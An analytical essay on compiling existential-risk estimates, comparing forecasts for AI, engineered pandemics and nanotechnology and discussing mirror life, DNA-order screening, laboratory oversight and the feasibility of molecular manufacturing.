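In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord published his own estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe, in the wide sense, over the century to 2120.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
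| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Ord wrote that the numbers are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. AI ranks first, as it did in 2008, when it tied with nanotechnology weapons. Nanotechnology no longer has its own row.

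Aird (2020) recorded these estimates in a public database alongside all the others he could find, and announced it under the name MichaelA in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020). He wrote that the Oxford survey had influenced his choice of career and probably many other people's decisions, even though it had only 13 participants, according to the appendix to Beard and colleagues' review. He expected people to rely on Ord's numbers in the same way for the next dozen years, and thought a wide range of estimates would make them less likely to fix on one.

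The estimates in the database vary widely. For AI, they run from James Fodor's 0.05%, which covers only one particular pathway, to Buck Shlegeris's 50%. For engineered disease, Ord's 1 in 30 is more than 30,000 times as high as the one in a million that Pamlin and Armstrong gave synthetic biology in 2015. Some of the estimators had little faith in their own numbers. Paul Christiano, who put the loss from failing to align AI at about 10% of the future's expected value, said, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." Aird also warned that the estimates are unlikely to be independent, since many of the estimators had probably talked or read each other's work. Agreement among them may therefore be much weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

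### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When Beard and colleagues wrote, no superforecasters had tried to predict human extinction. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, typically about world events in the coming year. Their advantage shrinks noticeably on questions that look more than a year ahead.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, tested whether superforecasters and experts could agree. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants forecast the chance of extinction from each of several causes, and the chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They then spent months trying to persuade one another, with incentives for accurate forecasts and good arguments.

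Superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts, about eight times as high. The superforecasters' median probability of a biological catastrophe by 2100 was 1.8% for diseases of every kind and 0.8% for engineered ones. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were the more pessimistic group, especially about long-run threats from AI.

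Individuals disagreed far more than the groups did. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* converts the forecasts to yearly risks and excludes forecasts of exactly zero. The geometric mean of the rest is 0.0055% a year for AI and 0.0136% for all causes together, so AI accounts for about two-fifths of the total. But the fifth-percentile forecast for AI is only about 1/4,500 of that mean.

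Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The earlier working paper, *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), calls this the tournament's most puzzling scientific result, because the participants had exchanged millions of words and had good reasons to persuade each other. A misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain the gap over AI. The two groups probably started from different assumptions about how the world works, which nobody could test within four months.

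The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by the middle of 2025. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

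This counts against the superforecasters' low figure for AI, but less than it might seem to. Experts in climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and they were less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists expect more progress in their own fields, and AI happened to be the field that advanced quickly. Over all 38 questions, the difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two trivial rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend.

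The Institute also found that the correlations between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, so short-term accuracy currently provides little help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

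### From population loss to extinction

*Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) multiplies the likelihood of each type of catastrophe by the odds that it would lead to extinction. Grilo took the likelihoods from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where users had predicted how likely each type was to kill more than 10% of humanity this century, and more than 95%. He based the odds of extinction on Rodriguez's guesses in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*. She put the odds at less than 1 in 10,000 if half of humanity died and roads, buildings and climate remained intact, and at between 1% and 10% if 90% died amid wrecked infrastructure and severe climate change. Even without such damage, she guessed that extinction would become more likely than survival once only 8,000 to 80,000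 people remained. She called her work a first step.

For synthetic biology, Grilo assumed that infrastructure and climate would survive undamaged. His calculation then has three lines.

| Share of humanity killed | Probability | Extinction odds | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10% | 90.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% to 95% | 8.74% | 0.0413% | 0.004% |
| Over 95% | 0.864% | 25.1% | 0.217% |
| Total | | | 0.220% |

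Nearly all of the total comes from the last line, so it depends heavily on the assumed 25.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of Grilo's method. He assumed that the odds of extinction rise linearly between a few fixed points and that all losses within a band are equally likely. Almost all of the top band lies below a loss of 99.99%, where he put the odds at under 0.2%. On these assumptions, the average for the band should be about 0.2%, less than a hundredth of the figure he used, and he does not explain the difference. Using 0.2% instead reduces the total for synthetic biology from 0.220% to about 0.006%.

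Little evidence supports either average. A disease capable of killing 95% of humanity might kill nearly everyone it reached, which would make losses close to 100% more common than an even spread implies. But the result changes fortyfold depending on how one band is treated, so it can't be considered a measurement.

Grilo's other results were 2.84% for AI and 0.245% for nanotechnology. Nearly a quarter of the nanotechnology figure comes from disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity, because he treated some loss of life from nanotechnology as certain and assumed a one in three chance that it would come with both wrecked infrastructure and a changed climate.

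Even without Grilo's extinction odds, the Metaculus forecasts imply that 75% of AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity would kill more than 95%. The equivalent shares are 44% for nanotechnology and 9% for synthetic biology. The Oxford survey put the three technologies in the same order, but the Metaculus forecasts come from a different and presumably larger group of people. As Grilo pointed out, the forecasts have a serious flaw. Metaculus users gave a 7.20% chance that AI would kill more than 95% of humanity and only a 4.16% chance that anything would, but the first probability cannot be higher than the second.

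### Different periods and thresholds

The exercises so far have produced five figures for AI. Comparing any two rows of the table below requires checking what each one measures.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction | 2008 to 2100 | 5% |
| Ord | Any existential catastrophe | 2020 to 2120 | 10% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction | 2022 to 2100 | 0.38% |
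| Tournament, experts | Extinction | 2022 to 2100 | 3% |
| Grilo | Extinction, possibly later, after a catastrophe this century | 2022 to 2100 | 2.84% |

If the risk is the same every year, converting between periods is simple. A probability P over n years becomes, over m years,

1 − (1 − P)^(m/n)

The 5% estimate from 2008 covers 92 years. Over the thirty years that Congress specified in the 2022 Act, it becomes 1 − 0.95^(30/92), or about 1.7%. Comparing the unconverted 5% with a thirty-year estimate would overstate the 2008 figure threefold.

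Constant risk is a reasonable assumption for asteroids but a poor one for new technologies. If nobody could build a dangerous superintelligence in the first thirty years, the risk in that period would be zero, and the entire 5% would fall in the remaining 62 years. Anyone compiling a catalogue should therefore ask experts about each period directly and use the formula only for old estimates.

Differences in severity are harder to adjust for, because the adjustment requires the odds that a catastrophe leads to extinction. The superforecasters' 0.8% is for an engineered disease that kills a tenth of humanity, so it can't be compared directly with the Oxford survey's 2% for extinction. Multiplying the 0.8% by the survey's ratio of 20% gives a 0.16% chance of extinction. Grilo's figures imply odds of about 2.3% at nearly the same threshold, which gives 0.018%. The same forecast therefore produces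 two answers that differ by a factor of nine.

Estimators also make different assumptions about how people will respond to these risks. Ord allowed for the likelihood that humanity will take them more seriously as they grow, while Beard and colleagues generally interpret estimates as based on efforts continuing at their present level. Anyone using Ord's 1 in 10 to calculate the benefit of extra safety research would therefore start from a number that already includes some of that benefit.

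### Who makes the estimates

Cremer and Kemp criticise the field as well as the arithmetic. They describe a field that works mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, depends heavily on very rich donors, and relies on moral views that few people hold. They argue that its assumptions are hidden in abstract definitions and tools, where they can distort which risks researchers put first and which policies they recommend.

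The exercises above give this criticism some support. The Oxford survey and Ord's table came from the same institute, and the survey's participants had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophe. Aird concedes that people who make such estimates tend to be unusually worried about the subject to begin with. Values also affect the estimates. Cremer and Kemp point out that under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. Two people could therefore agree about everything that will happen this century and still give different figures for existential risk. This is a good reason to keep the probability of extinction in its own column, since judging whether humanity has gone extinct doesn't require a theory of value.

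Precise numbers can also mislead, because a figure such as 2.84% looks like a measurement even when it is a product of guesses. Beard and colleagues complain that experts tend to surround precise figures with vague language when they could state a range. They blame the experts' concern for their reputations, since admitting uncertainty makes a judgement look less credible.

The reply is that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesses. Aird argues that explicit estimates are probably much better than words like "plausible", which different readers can interpret as very different probabilities. A reader of his database suggested adding the physicist Frank Tipler's remark that he now thinks humans will be wiped out this century. Aird added the quotation but left the estimate blank, because he couldn't tell whether Tipler meant a chance above 50% or only that people should worry more.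 Nobody can measure how far off such a remark was, or combine it with other estimates. Grilo could see that the Metaculus forecasts contradicted each other, and the Institute could measure how far forecasters had underestimated AI, only because the forecasts were numerical.

The reply has limits, because the estimates that matter most are the hardest to check. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that feedback on accuracy arrives slowly in this field and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The reply also doesn't address who takes part. Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of people to judge these questions, which seems right for questions of value. The case is weaker for questions of fact, since a sample of the educated public did far worse than either group on the tournament's short-term questions.

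A catalogue can answer part of the objection by reporting how uncertain its numbers are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses separate terms for how likely something is and how confident its authors are, and Beard and colleagues recommend this practice as a model. Using the figures above, the entry for AI might read "extinction by 2100: 0.4% to 5%; confidence low; opinion only; groups disagree after debate". The range is wide, but anyone who thinks it is wrong can see which estimates it came from and what they would have to dispute.

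## Synthetic biology as an entry

The row for synthetic biology has four pathways: a laboratory accident, a state weapons programme, an attack by a small group, and the creation of mirror life (organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in all known life). The first three would start a pandemic of a more or less familiar kind, but mirror life might cause a kind of harm that no disease has caused. The most detailed estimates for this row were made before the warnings about mirror life.

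### Accidents, armies and small groups

A laboratory worker could be accidentally infected and start an outbreak that is not contained. Most of the concern about such accidents is over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a microbe new or stronger properties, often to learn how a natural microbe might change.

States have the longest record of developing biological weapons. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) list eleven states that ran offensive programmes at some time between 1915 and 2000, and count 18 cases of use or possible use. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, though one started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to build a weapon capable of ending humanity, but they worry that deterrence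 could create a reason to, especially if the ban under the Biological Weapons Convention broke down.

Small groups have mostly failed at bioterrorism. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a count of 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, in which the only deaths were the five caused by the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. A few groups have wanted to kill far more people, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which sought biological weapons to cause human extinction. They lacked the skill, but this may become less of an obstacle as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI models get better at helping amateurs.

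### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would consist entirely of the opposite forms.

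In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life*, which warned against trying to create mirror organisms. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and several scientists who had previously seen such organisms as a long-term goal. They thought the necessary technology was at least a decade away, and they published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. Later, in Think Global Health, members of the group estimated 10 to 30 years.

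Researchers at the National University of Singapore explain the argument in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The most plausible first mirror organism is a bacterium. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not notice a mirror bacterium or react strongly enough to it. This would apply to animals and plants as well as people, so one organism could infect a very wide range of species. Most antibiotics are also handed, so they would probably do little. Chemists could make mirror antibiotics far more easily than a mirror organism, but antibiotics work much less well without an adequate immune response.

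A mirror bacterium might also multiply in soil and water, because the viruses and microscopic predators that keep natural bacteria in check might fail to recognise it. It would start at a disadvantage, however, because it could use fewer of the nutrients there.

Either half of the argument could be wrong. A bacterium that found too little to eat would stay rare however well it avoided predators. British science advisers have also noted that a mirror structure could make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. The Singapore researchers concede that many of the claimed risks are extrapolations. Scientists can test parts of the argument on mirror molecules, which don't multiply, but they could confirm some of it only by making the organism.

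In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that they had assembled a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Building a mirror bacterium would require similar skills, although SpudCell is not a mirror cell and, by the usual definition, isn't alive.

### Three estimates

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three indirect methods to estimate the chance that biological weapons end humanity, and described the results as initial guesses.

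The first figure is the Oxford survey's estimate of a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. The survey question was the right one, but the results did not account for response bias, and nobody had checked beforehand whether the participants could estimate probabilities well.

The second method starts from Gryphon Scientific's 2015 assessment of gain-of-function research. Gryphon put the chance that an accident in such research in the United States causes a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon judged to be about as serious as accidents. They then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States, which gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They also assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction or a permanent collapse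 of civilisation.

They call that last number "somewhat arbitrary", and the result is directly proportional to it. The method also covers only one kind of research and leaves out state weapons programmes and groups that start from scratch.

For the third method, they used the finding that deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law. The chance that an attack kills more than x people is

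P = x^(−a)

Researchers have estimated the exponent a at about 0.5 for attacks with chemical and biological weapons, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then 5,000,000,000^(−0.5), or about 0.0014%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that a disaster on this scale leads to extinction. For wars, they used an exponent of 0.41 and one new war every two years, and assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the very worst wars.

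The table splits the results into the catalogue's two probability columns. The last column multiplies the yearly figures by 100, except for the survey.

| Method | Catastrophe counted | Chance per year | Extinction odds | Risk over a century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | Extinction | | | 2% (to 2100) |
| Pathogen research | Global pandemic | 0.016% to 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
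| Terrorism | Over 5 billion dead | 0.0014% | 10% | 0.014% |
| Biological warfare | Over 5 billion dead | 0.0005% | 10% | 0.005% |

The power law has the usual weakness of extrapolation, since no recorded attack killed anywhere near five billion people. The assumed frequency is also a problem, because the formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, while the figure of one attack a year includes hoaxes and attacks that hurt nobody. Only one of the 42 incidents counted was fatal, so using fatal attacks alone would lower the terrorism figure about fortyfold.

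The largest figure in the last column is 12,500 times the smallest. Part of the gap arises because survey respondents could allow for future technology, whereas the other methods rely on past wars, past attacks and research that already existed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call those methods conservative because the main danger they foresee is that advanced weapons will become much easier to build. The 0.8% chance that superforecasters gave for an engineered disease killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 is probably a better starting point for the likelihood column, since it at least has a clear threshold.

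Millett and Snyder-Beattie also argue that uncertainty about a very low estimate is a reason for more concern. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a model that puts the yearly risk at one in a million, and thinks the risk would be one in a thousand if the model were wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's figure. The reasoning is sound, but nearly all of that risk comes from the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is a guess.

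None of the three methods covers mirror life. The range of 10 to 30 years is a judgement about when somebody could make a mirror organism and doesn't indicate how likely anyone is to do so or to let it escape. The catalogue needs separate estimates for those steps.

### Why killing everyone is much harder

A disease that reached 99% of humanity and killed 99% of the people it reached would leave about 160 million survivors. Roughly half would never have caught it, and the other half would have recovered. For the number of survivors to fall to 80,000, the upper end of Rodriguez's range for when extinction becomes the more likely outcome, no more than one person in 100,000 could survive.

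Several things make it very difficult for a pathogen to kill everyone. Some people live on remote islands or in other places with few visitors. Immune systems vary, and a few people may carry a rare genetic resistance. When people start dying, others stay at home and close borders, and doctors look for treatments. The pathogen may also evolve to be less deadly, because a microbe that kills its host quickly often has less time to spread.

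History offers some evidence on the other side. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that European diseases killed 95% of the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98% of the Western Abenaki, two Native American peoples with no immunity to them. Disease has also wiped out some amphibian species and a species of rat on Christmas Island. These populations were all far smaller and less widely spread than humanity. Some existing diseases kill almost every untreated patient and others reach almost every community, but no known disease does both. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think that evolution is unlikely to produce such a disease but that biotechnology might.

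An accident would leave almost all of these protections in place, because it would probably release a single pathogen into a world trying to stop it. A state could do more damage by releasing several diseases at once, in a war that had already wrecked hospitals and supply chains. But most governments want their own people to survive, and a vaccinated population would be a very large group of survivors. A group that wanted everyone dead would not hold back in this way, though it would probably have far fewer resources.

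Mirror life weakens the argument most. If human immune systems all failed for the same reason, variation between them would save few people. Remoteness would help less against a bacterium that lived in soil and infected animals, and avoiding other people would not protect anyone who could catch it from the ground. The bacterium might also destroy crops. **The extinction odds are probably low for the first three pathways, but for mirror life they are unknown and could be high**, so a single figure for the whole row would hide the difference.

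### Screening DNA orders

The grid below is a rough judgement of what each measure could do about each pathway.

| Measure | Accident | State programme | Small group | Mirror life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening of DNA orders | Little | Little | Much | Unclear |
| Laboratory oversight | Much | Little | Some | Some |
| Early detection | Much | Some | Some | Doubtful |
| Protective equipment and clean air | Much | Some | Some | Some |
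| Limits on mirror life | None | None | None | Much |

Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Screening would mainly stop small groups that couldn't make the DNA themselves, since a government with its own laboratories doesn't need to order it.

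Companies have had screening software since the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). Serious attacks are so rare that their absence is little evidence of how well the software works. Tests with realistic mock orders would be better evidence. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad, Janika and Tessa of Sentinel Bio set targets for 2030 that more than 80% of providers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in such tests. They also want disclosures to leave attackers unsure which providers might let an order through, so the most informative results will probably stay secret. Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA provider, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that comparing orders with known threats becomes less reliable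 as AI produces sequences unlike anything in nature.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national DNA screening policy that will take full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

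The policy does not apply to private laboratories that take no federal money. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and Gammack points out that skipping it may win the supplier orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays the views of several experts whom *Science* interviewed about the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure that NIST would get the money to carry it out. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins called screening one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

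Congress could close the gap by making screening compulsory. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking it to do so, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would require every gene synthesis provider to screen, and a House bill also addresses the problem. Neither had become law by mid-November.

Other countries also matter, because customers can order from abroad. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that the European Union, Britain and New Zealand have made screening part of their biosecurity policy, but that many providers elsewhere are not required to screen. China has about 34% of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an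 inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies might adopt American standards anyway to keep their American customers. This would work better if the American rules covered all buyers.

### Laboratory oversight

Oversight mainly blocks the accident pathway. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for gain-of-function research that it classes as dangerous. An independent body must review borderline proposals before an agency can fund them. Scientists whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The policy doesn't ban privately funded research, and according to a footnote, banning it would take further legislation.

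The evidence that the policy will help comes mostly from calculation. By Gryphon's figures, halving the amount of such research worldwide would halve the yearly chance of a pandemic from it, but the highest of those figures is fifty times the lowest. Some of the work may move to private or foreign laboratories. Infectious disease experts also fear that the restrictions will leave countries less prepared for natural outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, which reduces this tradeoff between risks but does not remove it.

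Funding rules do little about secret state programmes, which fall under the Biological Weapons Convention. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote, the convention's support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. The equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest greatly expanding the biological unit, which would still cost much less than improving health systems around the world.

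### Detection, masks and air

Early detection gives people time to react before an outbreak becomes global. The World Bank estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that the same spending would lower the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone who designed a disease to kill everybody would try to make it resist medical treatment. Both numbers are assumptions rather than measurements. The International Health Regulations require countries to maintain basic systems for detecting and responding to outbreaks, but in 2014 only a third of countries reported meeting the requirements.

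A test for one disease can't detect a new one, and a vaccine usually protects against only the disease it was made for. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore favour methods that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as sequencing the genetic material in patients' samples and developing vaccine templates that researchers can adapt quickly. Mirror life might defeat even these methods, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that it could evade detection systems designed for natural life.

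Respirators and clean indoor air depend even less on which pathogen is spreading. Filters trap particles physically, so they would work about as well against an engineered virus or an airborne mirror bacterium as against a natural microbe of similar size. Partial protection can be enough, because an outbreak shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose each patient would normally infect ten people. If respirators block 80% of infections and cleaner air blocks 60% of the rest, the number falls to 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the outbreak dies out, whereas it would keep growing with either measure alone.

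People take off their masks to eat and sleep, and neither measure stops a disease that spreads through food or touch. Stocks of respirators would matter most for the workers who keep water, power and food supplies running, because they can't stay at home. The American policies of July and November 2026 regulate what laboratories study and buy, but provide for neither measure.

### Limits on mirror life

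Nearly all proposals on mirror life aim to prevent its creation. RAND's strategy of July 2026, which Homeland Security News Wire summarises in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, and that there will probably be few reliable warning signs. The strategy calls on the United States to work openly with other scientific powers, above all China, because secrecy or an agreement among allies alone could start the race that everyone needs to avoid.

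Nobody knows yet whether limits on mirror organisms work, since the technology doesn't exist. They have one advantage over most arms control, because a mirror organism offers little beyond the achievement of making it, and scientists would lose relatively little under a ban. Some governments might still want one as a weapon if they believed they could control it.

In March 2026, a scientific advisory board to the UN Secretary-General called the risks of mirror organisms "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. The American policy of July counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes it ineligible for federal money, though the policy mentions it only in a one-line footnote. No binding global ban exists, and many of the restrictions don't apply to privately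 funded work.

Scientists who agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium still disagree about which earlier steps to restrict. The techniques that would help build one also produce useful drugs and diagnostic tests. Banning only the finished organism might come too late, while banning mirror molecules would stop valuable research that poses little danger. The Singapore researchers propose scrutinizing a project more closely as it combines more of the capabilities needed to build the organism, but RAND notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

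## Nanotechnology as an entry

Nobody can yet build the machines this entry covers, and experts still disagree about whether they are possible at all. Anyone cataloguing the risk has to consider that question before rating the likelihood of a catastrophe.

### Nanomaterials and molecular manufacturing

The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The definition covers carbon nanotubes and many other materials already in use, which can harm health because they are tiny and chemically reactive. But in a brief review, *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), the foundation Open Philanthropy said it knew of no argument that these materials could cause a global catastrophe.

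The catastrophic scenarios all involve molecular manufacturing, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and developed in more technical detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). He envisions a factory, the size of a desktop or larger, that takes in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon and nitrogen. Huge numbers of tiny devices press reactive molecules together at precise locations, following a data file much as a 3D printer does. *Nanosystems* proposes that each device could perform more than a million operations a second, and that a factory could make a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

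A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. One device that placed a million pairs of atoms a second would need about 800 billion years to assemble it, so finishing in three hours would take about 2.5 quadrillion devices working at once. The only plausible way to get that many is for the machinery to make more machinery, and most of the danger comes from this ability. Drexler argued that machinery could do this, and that a production system could double its capital stock in under 10,000 seconds.

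### Goo, weapons and arms races

The "grey goo" scenario of runaway self-copying machines goes back to Drexler's 1986 book, but he later played it down. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Drexler explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that the paper showed manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient with systems that don't replicate themselves. A factory bolted to a desk and dependent on prepared chemicals can't spread uncontrollably. Drexler complained that talk of goo had diverted attention from serious issues such as strategic competition.

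He and Phoenix still thought that runaway replicators were physically possible, but that somebody would have to design them deliberately. Phoenix thought someone would probably try eventually. Both considered other dangers more likely and more urgent.

One of these is the cheap mass production of weapons. Open Philanthropy's review lists new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium as especially worrying. A small group with one factory could use cheap materials to build more factories and then an arsenal, without the large industrial base that reveals such projects today. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, consider this mass production by small groups a bigger military worry than any government use of the technology. They add that governments could use the same technology to make better sensors and find hidden arsenals.

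The other is an arms race between states. Phoenix suggested that exponential growth in weapons could give the leading state a decisive advantage, or tempt a state to stop a rival by force. How unstable this would be depends on the doubling time. If factories double every 10,000 seconds, a state that starts one day earlier has about 400 times as many as its rival, as long as materials and energy last. If they double every three days, it has only about a quarter more.

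Umbrello and Baum reply that arms races are not inevitable. Of some 200 states, only ten have built nuclear weapons, and only two of those entered an unlimited arms race. They also expect most governments to want precise weapons rather than very destructive ones. The comparison with nuclear weapons is doubtful, though, because, as Bostrom pointed out, nanotechnology requires no rare isotopes or easily spotted factories.

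Some of this danger belongs in other rows. If terrorists used a nanofactory to make a virus, doctors would have to stop it, so that risk goes under synthetic biology. A war fought with cheaply made nuclear warheads goes under nuclear war. The nanotechnology row covers self-copying machines and weapons that only a nanofactory could make, or make in such numbers, with a note of how much the technology adds to the other rows. Umbrello and Baum also discuss a permanent dictatorship that relies on large numbers of cheap, unobtrusive cameras. That would go in the column for catastrophes that people survive.

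### The dispute over feasibility

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Smalley argued that no machine could pick up single atoms and put them in chosen positions, because its fingers would also be made of atoms. The fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. His devices would guide molecules into place, much as ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, join molecules in a programmed order without gripping individual atoms. Smalley replied that ribosomes need water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make, but Drexler's designs did not use water. The two argued in *Chemical & Engineering News*, and none of the five specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed called the exchange conclusive.

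Congress asked the US National Academies to look into the question. Their 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, gave it four pages, which Open Philanthropy summarises. The committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But its discussion was even shorter, and seems to have been about the all-purpose "assemblers" Drexler described in 1986 rather than the factories he described in 1992.

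Open Philanthropy's interviewees generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle, but they disagreed about how much of it was. The physicist Philip Moriarty thought it would work only for a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, another physicist, doubted that anyone could get from "soft" machines made of DNA or protein to the "hard" ones in Drexler's designs.

Umbrello and Baum cite the ribosome as proof of principle, but it proves less than they suggest. Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, separates three claims that the argument tends to run together:

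- Some precise machine can assemble small molecules into useful products. Ribosomes already do.
- A complex system of stiff parts can do so in a vacuum at high speed. Snodin gives this about a 50% chance of being possible.
- Such a system can also make a wide range of high-performance products, quickly and for $1,000 a kilogram or less. Given the previous claim, he puts this at 10% to 50%, which makes 5% to 25% overall.

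He guesses 20% to 70% for a broader category he calls advanced nanotechnology, which includes other designs with similar powers. He warns that all these numbers are unstable and come from fairly shallow thinking.

### What laboratories can do now

When Snodin wrote, he thought that moving atoms with microscopes had hardly improved since IBM first did it in 1989. A Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has since reported clear progress. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and two papers in 2026 extended it.

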